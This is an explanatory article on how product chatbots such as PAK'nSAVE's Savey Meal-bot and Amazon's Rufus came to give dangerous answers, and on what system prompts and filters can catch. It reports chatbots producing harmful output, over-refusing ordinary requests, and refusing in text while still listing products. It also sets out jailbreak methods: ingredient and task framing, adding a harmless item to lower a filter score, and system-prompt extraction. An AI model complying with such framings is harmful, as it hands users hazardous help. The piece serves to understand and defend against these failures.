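# How product chatbots come to give dangerous instructions, and what their filters can and cannot catch

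## What a product chatbot is made of and where a dangerous answer can be stopped

A product chatbot is a chat program that a company offers for one purpose, such as suggesting recipes, answering questions about a shop's goods or talking to a child through a toy. The company can build it on an existing general model, which is a large language model trained to answer on almost any subject. The company then adds a product wrapper, which consists of the form where the user types, standing instructions, filters, terms of use and perhaps a search of the company's catalogue. Many products can use the same general model.

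Older chatbots matched each question to a reply that somebody had already written and approved. A general model composes a new reply every time, so nobody at the company has read the answer before the customer does. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), written for the American research organisation MITRE, describes 52 incidents, selected from a public database of AI failures, in which a chatbot's own output had led, or could have led, to a bad outcome. In one of them, an eating-disorder charity's chatbot gave weight-loss advice to people who had come for help. Savey Meal-bot, a supermarket's recipe bot, failed in the same general way when it accepted bleach as an ingredient.

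### One message, from the form to the screen

Suppose a user of a recipe product types "what can I cook with rice and eggs?" The product company designs the form that receives this message. It can let users type anything into a free text box or limit them to choosing groceries from a menu. The form can also collect facts that later parts of the product couldn't work out from the message, such as that the meal is for a baby.

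The input filter comes next and checks the user's message before it reaches the model. The product company can write its own filter or rent one. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out a set called Bedrock Guardrails, which checks both users' messages and the model's answers. The product company chooses which filters to combine and what notice a user gets when one of them blocks something. It can also limit the check to the user's latest message, leaving out the system instructions and the earlier conversation. The filter then misses a danger that is only apparent from two messages together, such as "my guest is allergic to nuts" followed a minute later by "which sauce goes with the rice?" An input filter can stop a message before the model has written anything, but it can't examine the answer, so a harmless-looking message about rice and eggs passes even if the answer will be dangerous.

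Some products divert certain questions at this point. Stanley and Lettie recommend using text that staff approved in advance wherever a wrong answer could do serious damage, and leaving only the remaining questions to the model. They note that the weakness of this approach is the need to list every such question.

The product then combines the user's message with its system prompt, the standing instructions that the product company writes and the model receives with every message. For the recipe product, these might read: "You are a friendly recipe assistant. Suggest dishes from the user's ingredients and do not discuss other subjects." The general model receives these instructions along with the user's message, any earlier conversation and any search results, and produces an answer, for example a suggestion to make egg fried rice. The model's supplier controls how it was built, including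 the safety training that teaches it to refuse or redirect harmful requests. The model usually has more context and more ways to respond than any other part, since it can refuse, ask a question, or answer and add a warning.

An output filter checks the finished answer, so any dangerous content is in the text it examines. The product company again chooses the settings. Stanley and Lettie warn that such checks "might block useful outputs or fail to block harmful outputs". A filter's error is called a miss if it passes a dangerous exchange and a false alarm if it blocks a harmless one. A company with enough staff can then have a person review the answer before the product displays it. The company can also attach a caution or a link to the source of the recipe, though users may ignore a disclaimer.

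### Why a system prompt is an instruction and not a limit

The model behind a recipe bot can also produce text about chemistry, medicine and tax law. Training stored this ability in the same numerical parameters as the recipes, and the product runs on all of them. The system prompt is additional text on which the model bases its answer. It makes answers about cooking far more likely, but it removes nothing from the model, so other answers remain possible.

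No program code enforces the instructions either. A password check rejects every wrong password because a programmer wrote that rule into it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the priority of a system prompt over a user's message as "not directly programmed but learned by models". One of the paper's test cases shows that this learned priority can fail even when the user isn't trying to trick the model. The system prompt set up an assistant for writing sales emails and told it to avoid other subjects. The user could not work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asked for a cold email to Apple's Tim Cook requesting help. GPT-4o declined and offered to help with a sales email instead. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, wrote the email to Cook.

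Models followed system prompts less reliably as the number of rules grew. When Mu and colleagues added between one and 20 simple if-then rules to the prompt of a text adventure game, the pass rate of early-2025 models fell towards zero as the number of rules increased. Prompts from real assistants contained 5.1 rules on average. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports that six models followed single constraints in 74.8 to 90.8 per cent of cases when nothing contradicted them. When one instruction was in the system prompt and a conflicting one was in the user's message, their placement did not reliably determine which one the models followed. Newer models may well do better on both tests, but they still learn from training which instructions take priority.

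A company might respond by writing stricter instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured what that buys. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts and used signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate skill from caution. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. F is then the rate of false alarms, and 1 − H the rate of misses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, and two numbers follow:

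d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates unsafe requests from safe ones more cleanly when it refuses. A lower c means that it refuses more readily, whatever the request. When the instructions changed from vague to explicit, with a default for doubtful cases, average c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a change too small to be statistically significant. These averages correspond to refusing about 80 of every 100 unsafe requests instead of 75, and about 6 of every 100 safe ones instead of 5. The stricter prompt therefore helps, mostly by making the model more cautious with all requests. The evidence for the newest systems is limited, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on only 28 to 30 of the requests, compared with 850 for the ten open-weight models.

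Specific facts in the system prompt can matter more than general strictness. *MinorBench* (2025) tested models on questions unsuitable for children. Most models still answered many of them when the system prompt said only that the chatbot was for children. Scores improved sharply when the prompt gave the child's age as 12.

### Four kinds of filter

A denylist, which the American standards agency NIST calls a blocklist, blocks the words or items on it and allows everything else. An allowlist accepts only what is on it and, as IEEE's *Whitelists* explains, blocks the rest by default, which gives a stronger guarantee where the permitted items can be defined well. CodePath's programming guide *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting* adds that allowlists suit values that can be listed in full but are impractical for free text. A company can list groceries but not every acceptable sentence about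 dinner, so its choice between fixed items and free text largely determines which kind of list it can use.

A topic filter checks whether a message belongs to the product's subject. The company can run it as a separate program (Bedrock Guardrails, according to AWS, includes both word filters and denied topics) or rely on the system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested the system prompt approach with 21 single-purpose assistants on each of 20 open-weight models. On average, the models failed to turn away 12.24 per cent of plainly off-topic questions, and they failed far more often when the question resembled the assistant's own task. One Mistral model refused 99.91 per cent of the plainly off-topic questions in English but accepted only 73.14 per cent of the questions it was supposed to answer. The off-topic material consisted of ordinary exam questions, so these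 figures measure whether an assistant keeps to its subject, not whether its answers are safe.

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores a message or an answer for harm. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes one that gives each user message and model answer a confidence rating in each of six categories. Because a classifier learns from examples, it can recognise wordings that nobody listed. It also requires extra computing and wrongly blocks some questions, and Anthropic has published figures for both for its own classifiers.

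Each kind of filter can fail in both directions. In a recipe product the errors might look like this:

| Filter | A miss | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist of household chemicals | A bean salad that skips boiling the dried kidney beans, which are food and so not on the list | "Unbleached flour", because the word contains "bleach" |
| Allowlist of groceries | Almond milk for a guest with a nut allergy | "Aubergine", on a list that has only "eggplant" |
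| Topic filter for cooking | Advice to pour water on burning fat | A question about cooling a small burn from a hot pan, which looks medical |
| Safety classifier | Melon balls in a baby's lunch, a choking hazard | "How do I kill the bitterness in an aubergine?" |

The usual remedy is to put several filters in a row. Stanley and Lettie compare them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and a danger gets through only where the holes line up. This works when the filters miss different things, but the advice about burning fat could pass all four. Water and cooking fat are on the grocery list and not on any list of chemicals, the subject is cooking, and a classifier for violent or criminal language would detect none.

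### Danger without dangerous words

In *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems*, Mei, Kabir and colleagues (2022) sort text by how much reasoning it takes to connect the words to a physical injury. "Punch his face" is overtly unsafe because the words themselves are violent. The same kitchen advice as above, "Pour water on a grease fire", is covertly unsafe because anyone who follows it is likely to get hurt, but recognising this takes some knowledge of kitchens. Indirectly unsafe text, such as insults, is a separate class that may contribute to harm through a longer chain of events. A covert hazard is therefore a physical danger in a text that contains no threatening word and no stated bad intent.

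The danger can come from a missing fact, a false one, or two pieces of advice that are each sound but unsafe to follow together. It may also affect only some readers, as with the almond milk. Mei and colleagues point out that keywords and known patterns of language cannot find such text automatically. They were discussing how to collect examples for research, but a denylist has the same problem. *SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022) paired real-life situations with safe and unsafe advice and found that the language models of the time had trouble rejecting the unsafe advice.

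How visible a danger is also depends on the user. Some users want the dangerous answer. The input filter and the model's safety training can react to a stated purpose, but they have much less to react to when the user hides it behind an ordinary-looking request for a recipe or a purchase. Other users, perhaps journalists or bored customers, are curious and testing the product, with no intention of following the answer. Their requests often contain something obviously odd, like an item that has no place in a kitchen. Innocent users don't know about the hazard, so they don't mention it.

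This last case is the hardest to recognise from wording, and its remedies are different. Stanley and Lettie's catalogue separates "information enabling malicious actions" from "bad advice". They link six of 30 protective measures to the first and 25 to the second, although a link may mean only that they could explain how a measure might help. Their sample plan against bad advice starts at the input stage by rejecting every question on a chosen topic. A charity might do this with dieting, but the approach won't work for a recipe bot, which has to answer questions about food.

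The remaining safeguard is the model's own knowledge of hazards. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) tested this knowledge with questions from innocent users, such as a parent who is packing melon balls for a 10-month-old and asks what else to include. It turned 104 established safety facts into 10,428 such questions. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed on only 58 per cent of the facts, and general ability correlated only weakly with better results. That model is long out of date, but newer models still miss hazards. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), which combines pictures with questions, reports that Gemini 3 Pro failed to recognise the hazard in 29.7 per cent of cases.

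In the same test, Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, missed only 2.9 per cent when given a written safety policy for the relevant category of hazard. This suggests that models often have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it unless instructed to. A product company is well placed to give those instructions, because it knows whether it sells to parents or campers and can name their likely hazards in the system prompt. Such instructions differ from the general calls for caution that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested.

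Blocking the message is seldom the right response to an innocent user. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the example of whole cherry tomatoes, which children under 24 months should not eat, and points out that a refusal leaves the user unaware of the risk. A parent told only that the bot cannot answer may still serve the tomatoes whole.

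## The supermarket recipe bot that accepted bleach as an ingredient

In June 2023 PAK'nSAVE, a New Zealand discount supermarket chain whose parent company is the grocery group Foodstuffs, launched the Savey Meal-bot, a free website that turned leftovers into recipes. According to the launch notice, PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), customers would enter at least three ingredients and get a recipe that used them and a few pantry staples. The aim was to reduce food waste, which costs a New Zealand household about $1,500 a year, according to a survey cited in the notice.

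The bot ran on GPT-3.5, a general model from OpenAI. Staff at the chain's store in Thames tried it before the public did, and the launch notice mentions their Leftover Chicken Fried Rice and Coconut Banana Bread Pudding. A trial like this shows whether the bot works for people who want dinner, but reveals little about what happens when someone enters something other than food. More than 33,000 people had used the bot by 10 July, according to Foodstuffs' *PAK’nSAVE Savey Meal-bot* (2023). Potatoes were by far the most popular entry, followed by carrots and cheese.

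### From odd recipes to a toxic gas

The first recipes to attract attention on social media were merely unappetising. The Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* mentions an "oreo vegetable stir-fry". Users then began to enter inedible household products. On 4 August 2023, political commentator Liam Hehir posted that he had entered water, bleach and ammonia, and that the bot had returned a drink called "aromatic water mix" and recommended serving it chilled and enjoying its "refreshing fragrance".

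In Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI Meal-bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023), Hehir said he tried the bot because he had seen other people's strange recipes and wondered whether it had any warnings or safety checks. He did not intend to drink the result and thought anyone who drank it would have to be "a real idiot". Other users obtained recipes containing ant poison, glue, turpentine and human flesh, most of which reached the press only as screenshots. One recipe for an ant poison sandwich suggested a glass of water "to dilute the toxic flavours". An output filter that searched for the word "toxic" would have caught that recipe but passed the aromatic water mix.

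Mixing bleach and ammonia gives off chloramine, as the Australian broadcaster SBS reported, not chlorine gas, as Hehir's post and many headlines said. Chloramine irritates the eyes, nose, throat and lungs, and high concentrations can cause coma and death, so the reports that named the wrong gas did not exaggerate the danger.

### The company's reply and the changes that followed

A PAK’nSAVE spokesperson told the Guardian that the company was disappointed that "a small minority" had used the tool inappropriately, and promised to keep adjusting its controls. Foodstuffs told Newshub that it had included safeguards during development, among them "rules to prevent the use of items that aren’t ingredients". The company had therefore foreseen this kind of entry, but the bot accepted bleach despite the rules.

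Foodstuffs did not explain how the rules worked, so we can only infer why they failed. If they were sentences in the system prompt, the model would have followed them only most of the time, and perhaps less reliably when the rest of the prompt asked for a recipe using whatever the user had entered. If they were a denylist in the program code, bleach was missing from the list or the check did not work. According to the technology site Gizmodo, users found that the bot did not restrict ingredients and accepted cleaning products, glue and cat food. A working denylist of any length would probably have stopped at least some of these, so it is somewhat more likely that the rules were in the system prompt.

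Within days, testers were getting different results. When Benj Edwards of Ars Technica tried to reproduce some of the recipes on 10 August, he got the error "Invalid ingredients found, or ingredients too vague" (Edwards, 2023, *AI-powered grocery bot suggests recipe for toxic gas, "poison bread sandwich"*). *New Zealand supermarket AI meal planner app suggests poisonous recipes*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, reports that its testers got a chicken pasta recipe from ordinary groceries but the same error when they entered fabric conditioner, cookies and mint leaves.

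Other testers could no longer type anything. The Decoder's *GPT grocery bot generating poison recipes is a prime example* reports that the chain disabled manual entry and made shoppers select from a predefined list. The news site DailyAI found the same restriction. The company may have first checked typed entries and then replaced the text box with a fixed list, but that sequence is an inference, and so is any account of how the check worked. The error message could have come from an allowlist, a denylist or a model asked to judge each entry. The words "too vague" fit a denylist least well, because a denylist would let a vague entry through.

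PAK'nSAVE kept the bot running after the incident. In February 2024, Newshub's *How to save money and waste less food* still recommended it to readers. PAK'nSAVE retired the bot on 28 March 2025, after 144,000 visits and about 88,300 unique recipes, and gave no reason. Foodstuffs said the bot had produced 35,000 meal ideas by the time of the incident. If "meal ideas" and "unique recipes" mean the same thing, the bot produced about 40 per cent of its recipes in its first two months.

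### How ingredient framing works

Ingredient framing means entering a hazardous substance where a product expects a harmless one, such as food. It takes no technical skill. Hehir needed only three common words, which worked because of several features of the product.

One cause was the form itself. Asking a general chatbot "can I cook with bleach?" raises the question of whether bleach is edible, but typing "bleach" into an ingredients field doesn't, because the field's label already presents the entry as food. PAK’nSAVE did not publish its system prompt, but a recipe product has to send the model something like "write a recipe with these ingredients", so whatever the user typed would reach the model described as an ingredient.

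The bot also had to return a recipe. A human cook would leave out bleach, but Gizmodo found that the bot used every item entered. It turned turbinado sugar, radishes, Oreos and the cannabis extract CBD into a "Radish Oreo CBD Salad". Using every item suits a product intended to use up everything in the fridge, but it also means that a dangerous item stays in the recipe unless the company explicitly allows the model to drop it or return no recipe.

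The request, "Water, bleach, ammonia", also contained no harmful purpose. It is a list of ingredients with no threat or victim, so like the advice about burning fat, it would probably pass both a classifier for violent or criminal language and a topic filter for cooking.

Finally, the worst danger came from the combination of ingredients. Bleach and ammonia both have ordinary uses in cleaning, and the gas forms only when they are mixed. Mei and colleagues call this kind of covert hazard "incompatible information". In one of their examples, running for an hour and taking salmeterol, an asthma drug, can each raise the heart rate, but doing both at once can raise it dangerously.

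Mei and colleagues point out that never letting a bot combine two pieces of advice would make other answers unsafe. For example, someone helping a person with a severe allergic reaction should call the emergency services and also give epinephrine if it is available. The system therefore has to distinguish harmful combinations from necessary ones.

For a recipe bot, bleach and ammonia are an easy case. Nobody should drink either, so checking each ingredient separately would have been enough. Hehir told Newshub that such a check didn't seem "that hard" to add, and he was right about a product that deals only in food. A chatbot that gives cleaning advice can't rely on the same check, because it has to accept both products and still keep people from mixing them.

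### Why a model that knows the danger may not refuse

GPT-3.5 had at least some of the relevant knowledge. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's own ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, blocked a request for a recipe with water, bleach and ammonia and cited toxic gases. The Grocer's *How’s this recipe for a refreshing drink?* mentions another user whom ChatGPT advised against combining the substances. These attempts suggest that the product wrapper changed the outcome, although they were informal and the supermarket may have used a different version of the model or different settings.

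The best-known explanation for such failures comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which appeared a month before Hehir's test. *Jailbroken* proposes two general causes, the first of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a request can make the first two aims conflict with the third. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerfully compliant phrase. A refusal rarely follows such a phrase in ordinary text, and GPT-4 often went on to give the harmful answer. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer did so.

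The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from far larger and more varied text than developers use for safety training, so it can carry out requests in forms that the safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with encoded requests that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read but had probably never learned to refuse.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests, and tried the most effective attacks on another 317. Attacks built on the two causes succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the requests, including all 32 in the smaller set. An on-topic answer counted as a success even if it was inaccurate. The three models are now outdated, and the percentages are not a reliable guide to current ones.

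Both causes fit the recipe bot, though nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. The instruction to write a recipe conflicted with the aim of avoiding harm, and a grocery list that includes bleach looks unlike the openly harmful questions that typically appear in safety training. In the experiments, Wei and colleagues had to construct the pressure on the model themselves, whereas Hehir found it already built into the product. The company's instructions had the same effect as an attack, although their purpose was innocent.

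*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and tries to refine it by examining which areas of language each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests attacks that combine several techniques and reports that the results support mismatched generalisation. Both papers are about deliberate attacks, so they offer only indirect evidence about a shopper who fills in a form.

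Wei and colleagues also argue that larger models alone will not remove the problem. Competing objectives come from the way developers train models, and a more capable model can understand more kinds of request that its safety training missed. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. This seems partly right for a recipe bot. A newer model may well recognise the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia, because warnings about it are so common. Rarer dangerous combinations are harder to recognise, and each new product built on a model adds instructions that may compete with caution.

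### Early tests of physical danger

A language model had given similar advice in a study eight months before the bot's launch. Levy and colleagues gave GPT-3, the forerunner of GPT-3.5, the beginning of a sentence about someone who couldn't decide between ammonia and bleach, and the model completed it with advice to use both.

The example comes from their SafeText benchmark. They collected about 17,000 posts from two Reddit forums where people post bad advice as a joke. Five paid workers judged whether following each post could cause physical harm, and the researchers kept the 2,147 posts on which at least four agreed. Workers then judged whether a child would have the common sense to avoid the danger, and the researchers kept the 370 posts for which at least three of five said no. This removed most of the openly violent posts, since a child would recognise those. The researchers rewrote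 the rest as 367 everyday situations with 370 pieces of unsafe advice, and other workers added 1,095 pieces of safe advice.

Levy and colleagues then measured how often models produced unsafe advice themselves. Each model completed the 367 situations three times, giving 1,101 answers. People judged 0.5 per cent of GPT-3's answers to be physically unsafe, and 1.5 per cent of those from the older GPT-2. A version of GPT-2 with extra training on a database of common-sense facts did worse, at 7 per cent. The researchers attribute this partly to style, because the extra training had taught the model to recommend actions, whereas many of the other models' answers were too vague to follow. A recipe bot also has to recommend actions, so a low rate from a model that gives vague answers may be a poor guide to how often a recipe bot would give unsafe advice.

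Even a low rate can matter in a product that many people use. If 0.5 per cent of the Savey Meal-bot's 88,300 recipes had been unsafe, that would have been about 440 recipes. This only illustrates the scale, since GPT-3 was a different model with a different task.

In another experiment, Levy and colleagues showed GPT-3 each piece of advice with its situation and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the text could cause harm. It classified 88.8 per cent of the safe advice and 75.9 per cent of the unsafe advice correctly, so as a filter it would have missed about 24 of every 100 unsafe pieces and wrongly flagged about 11 of every 100 safe ones. It missed a suggestion to spray lubricant on squeaking car brakes. The researchers did not try different wordings of the question, which might have made the results better or worse.

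The two experiments measure different abilities. GPT-3 seldom volunteered dangerous advice, but it often failed to recognise such advice when somebody else had written it. Ingredient framing depends on this weakness, because the user supplies the dangerous combination and the model only has to accept it. Later tests by Chen and colleagues and in *OOD-MMSafe* indicate that the gap between the two abilities had narrowed but not closed. A company with a recipe product would still need to run its own tests on food, because a general score combines kitchen hazards with those involving cars and medicines.

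### The arithmetic of lists

Suppose a company wants to control combinations with a list. A household might contain 300 different foods, cleaning products and medicines. The numbers of possible pairs and of possible groups of three are:

Pairs: (300 × 299) ÷ 2 = 44,850

Triples: (300 × 299 × 298) ÷ 6 = 4,455,100

The Savey Meal-bot required at least three ingredients. Hehir entered exactly three, and only one pair of them was dangerous to combine.

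A denylist of single items cannot block the combination of bleach and ammonia while still allowing each product with everything else. To block that pair, the company has to list at least one of the two. If it lists ammonia, it blocks all 299 pairs that contain ammonia in order to prevent one. It also blocks 44,551 triples, most of which don't contain bleach.

The loss doesn't matter for a recipe bot, since no acceptable recipe contains ammonia, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot that answers questions about cleaning, gardening or medicines, because people have good reasons to ask about each item separately.

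The company could list pairs instead. At one minute each, an expert would need about 750 hours, or nearly 19 working weeks, to assess all 44,850. Assessing every triple would take about 36 years at 40 hours a week, but the expert wouldn't have to. Once the company has blocked a pair, the filter can reject all 298 triples that contain it, so the expert need only look for triples whose danger doesn't come from any pair. Grouping the items would save even more time. If the 300 items fell into 15 chemical classes, the expert would have only 120 pairs of classes to assess, counting each class with itself.

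Mei and colleagues propose something similar to this kind of database. They suggest adding safe and unsafe relations to a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts, so that a system can look up how two actions interact. The entries are then the difficult part, because somebody has to know that a branded bathroom spray contains bleach, and that a customer's "old stuff from the garage" might be almost anything. Even a perfect table of combinations leaves out quantity, temperature and time, which determine whether many foods are safe.

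### What a food-only list solves

The fixed list solved the problem that had made the news. The Decoder notes that it included neither ammonia nor human flesh. The company also no longer had to interpret brand names or misspellings, because shoppers could select only listed ingredients.

The change did not make the recipes safe. A forum thread about Boing Boing's *Supermarket chain's AI meal planner recommends recipes for “poison bread sandwiches”* contains two recipes that users posted after the change, though they may have obtained them earlier. The first was a "Red Energy Dip" with ingredients including an energy drink, baked beans, ice cream, prawns and eggs. The method was to fold beaten eggs into the mixture and chill it without cooking. The instructions left out the prawns, so a reader would have to guess whether to add them raw. The user had clearly chosen silly ingredients, but raw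 egg and undercooked shellfish are risks in serious recipes too.

The second recipe used bread, which was not among the listed ingredients. The user had selected cheese, coffee and bacon, and the instructions were to dip squares of bread in a mixture of coffee and bacon. Gizmodo had noticed before the change that the bot sometimes added bread or milk. The allowlist controlled what the shopper could enter, but apparently not what the model could write. A person with a milk allergy could therefore choose only suitable foods and still receive a recipe containing milk.

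An output filter could compare the finished recipe with the shopper's selection and reject or flag any added ingredients. It would still need information about the allergy, which the company could collect by adding a question to the form.

Unsafe storage is even harder to catch from a list of ingredient names. The bot was meant to use up leftovers, and their safety depends on how long they have been kept and at what temperature. "Cooked rice" is the same entry whether it was put in the fridge last night or has stood on the counter for two days. As launched, the bot took only ingredients as input, so the model could not have distinguished the two. It could have added a storage warning to every recipe with leftover rice or chicken, or the form could have included a field for the age of the food.

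A food-only list easily and reliably removes substances that nobody should eat. The remaining dangers come from how the food is prepared and stored, and from who eats it. A company has to address those through the model's instructions and by checking the finished recipe.

### The age check and the disclaimer

Before using the bot, customers had to confirm that they were at least 18 and would use it for its intended purpose. The notice quoted by Edwards said that the recipes "are not reviewed by a human being" and that the company did not promise that a recipe would have appropriate portion sizes, form a balanced meal or be "suitable for consumption". PAK’nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot™ Terms of Use* (2023) based this disclaimer partly on the claim that users were "interacting directly with the AI tool". That description leaves out the company's role in choosing the form, the instructions and the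 rules about ingredients.

Customers who read the notice did learn that no cook had tested the recipe, which is not obvious on a supermarket's website. A careful reader might then check a cooking time elsewhere. The notice may also have helped the company in a legal dispute, though how far such terms protect a business depends on local law.

The warning's value as a safeguard depends on who is using the bot. People who enter ant poison as a joke already know that the result is inedible, so they learn nothing from the warning. It gives the company grounds to call their behaviour misuse, as its spokesperson did, but it doesn't stop the bot from answering. Innocent users need the warning most, and for them it is too general. They had to use their "own judgement" before making a recipe, but a person who doesn't know that two cleaning products react, or that a certain food needs thorough cooking,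 has no reason to suspect that particular recipe. Gizmodo asked why the company had released the bot at all if it would not vouch that the meals were fit to eat.

The age check has similar limits. Customers only had to state their age, so a child could pass it by lying. Adults can also be unaware of a hazard. SafeText's examples of advice that might mislead a child include mistakes about car brakes and medicines that many adults could make.

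Neither measure reached everyone who might follow a recipe, because PAK'nSAVE encouraged customers to share the ones they liked. Someone who was sent a recipe would not have confirmed their age or agreed to any terms, and might not have known that a chatbot wrote it. A warning in the recipe itself would have reached them too.

ChatGPT's reported answers came closer to such a warning because they described the substances as dangerous to combine. The supermarket's later error message mentioned only invalid or vague ingredients, so a shopper who entered two cleaning products out of ignorance would have learned as little from it as the parent with the cherry tomatoes did.

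## Amazon's shopping assistant and the limits of topic filters

PAK'nSAVE could deal with bleach by making shoppers choose from a list of groceries. Amazon can't do the same, because its store sells hundreds of millions of products, many of them dangerous if misused, and its chatbot has to answer questions as well as find goods. Amazon announced the chatbot, Rufus, in February 2024. The company cautioned that the technology "won't always get it exactly right" (Retail Technology Innovation Hub, *Amazon's Doug Herrington discusses new generative AI powered shopping assistant called Rufus*). By 12 July, all customers in the United States had Rufus in their mobile app (Adegbola, 2024, *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is live for all U.S. customers*).

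Amazon says that by 2025 Rufus used a router, a program that chose between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model built on store data for each question. The company wanted Rufus to take a wide range of questions. One of its examples is "What’s the weather in Rome in April?", which a customer might ask before buying clothes for a trip. Amazon also encouraged customers to name a purpose, such as a day of golf or a themed birthday party, and let Rufus work out what to buy.

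Task framing exploits this arrangement by presenting a harmful request as an example of the product's normal job. A question about what to buy for a crime has the same form as one about what to buy for a party, and both are about shopping.

### Lasso Security's tests of July 2024

In July 2024, researchers at the security company Lasso saw a post showing Rufus answering questions unrelated to shopping, and published their own tests two days later. In *Bad Rufus*, Dror and Lanyado (2024) describe individual conversations but don't say how many attempts they made. Lasso sells protection for AI products, so it had a commercial interest in finding faults. Amazon has since replaced the version Lasso tested, but the results are still useful because the failures seem to have come from different parts of the product.

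The researchers first asked Rufus directly how to make an improvised incendiary weapon. It gave a detailed answer and suggested shops that sold the materials. Neither the model's safety training nor any filter stopped it. A shopping assistant should suggest materials to someone who wants to bake a cake, and Rufus did the same for a weapon. As with the recipe bot, instructions to complete a task can compete with the model's training to refuse. Users add to this pressure when they frame a request as a shopping task, asking only for supplies and not how to make anything. A topic filter cannot catch such a request, because asking for supplies is on topic for a shop.

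Next, the researchers asked where they could buy acid, and Rufus declined to answer. When they asked for a T-shirt and acid together, Rufus said it could not help with the T-shirt but listed shops that sold acid. The first refusal may have been a false alarm, because shops sell citric acid for baking and several acids for skin care. The change in response is more informative than that refusal, because adding a T-shirt to the request doesn't change how dangerous acid is.

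This may have happened because the filter gave the whole message a single score. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores 0.6 or more for danger, and that "acid" alone would score 0.8 and "T-shirt" 0. If the filter averaged the two, the combined message would score 0.4 and pass. Real classifiers don't simply average words, but harmless material can still lower a message's score. A company can guard against this by splitting the request into items, scoring each one and acting on the highest score, here 0.8. It would also have to check the whole message, because items that pass separately, such as bleach and ammonia, can be dangerous together.

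An averaged score doesn't explain why Rufus refused the harmless item and supplied the other. This suggests that the written reply and the list of shops came from separate processes, and another of Lasso's tests supports this. The researchers asked for products for "the perfect heist". Rufus replied that it could not help, but displayed matching products with links below the refusal. The danger was slight, as the same products might suit a fancy-dress party, but the same fault would matter far more if someone asked for something that could injure people.

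Amazon's descriptions of Rufus make it plausible that the assistant could refuse a request in text and still display the goods. According to an AWS engineering article reposted by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, Rufus retrieves information from Amazon's search results, which depend on the customer's query. DEJAN's *Rufus*, a marketing firm's reading of Amazon's public documents, adds that separate lookups fill in products and prices. The split could occur if one of these searches used the customer's original words while a filter checked only the reply. This is an inference, because Amazon has not published how its filters work.

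Amazon could prevent the contradiction with ordinary code that removes the product panel whenever the assistant refuses. It could also check each search before running it. *SafeSearch* (2025), a study of assistants that search the web, scores the search query separately from the final answer and counts queries about obtaining goods for wrongdoing as unsafe. Neither measure helps when the assistant doesn't refuse and the search terms look ordinary.

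Dror and Lanyado also persuaded Rufus to print what appeared to be its system prompt, after which it answered questions it had earlier refused. The model may have invented this text, and they don't mention Amazon confirming it. Even if the text was invented, the change in behaviour is consistent with Rufus relying at least partly on instructions that a conversation could weaken.

### When the danger is in an earlier message

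Futurism, a technology news site, tested Rufus by posing as a suicidal customer. Rufus generally declined to recommend products, even when the testers expressed suicidal intent indirectly. It offered encouragement and a helpline number, but the number was often wrong and sometimes had too many digits. The correct number for the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline is 988. The staff-approved text that Stanley and Lettie recommend for such cases would have prevented this error.

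In one conversation, Rufus declined and gave the right number. The testers then asked about rope, and Rufus recommended several products. As with the question about a sauce for a guest with a nut allergy, checking only the latest message would not have revealed a problem. Both the filter and the product search needed access to the earlier message.

Amazon told Futurism that it had red-teamed Rufus before launch, meaning that testers had tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and that it had since updated Rufus to provide the correct helpline. Soon after Futurism contacted the company, Rufus began to answer many of the test messages with an apparently prewritten text that gave the 988 number. It also started to decline questions about rope when they followed messages about death or suicide. Futurism had specifically mentioned rope to Amazon, and found that Rufus did not treat other potentially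 dangerous products the same way.

The repair therefore worked like a denylist that takes effect after a warning sign. Such a list is hard to complete because a general store sells so many things that a person in crisis could misuse. A broader rule would avoid the need to predict the next product by stopping all product suggestions once a customer has expressed suicidal intent. The assistant would then give only support until the company had some reason to lift the restriction. This rule would cause false alarms, for example when a bereaved customer mentions a suicide and then asks for a book about grief. Losing such a sale seems a minor problem for a shop, though the company would have to word the message carefully.

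### Python and spaghetti from a shop

In March 2026 people on social media began to share answers from Rufus that had little to do with shopping. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* describes one user who got a correct formula for a robotics problem. When the site tested Rufus itself, the assistant readily explained the differences between two families of computer processor, but it stopped partway through an answer about whether the AI boom would end that year. Further attempts failed.

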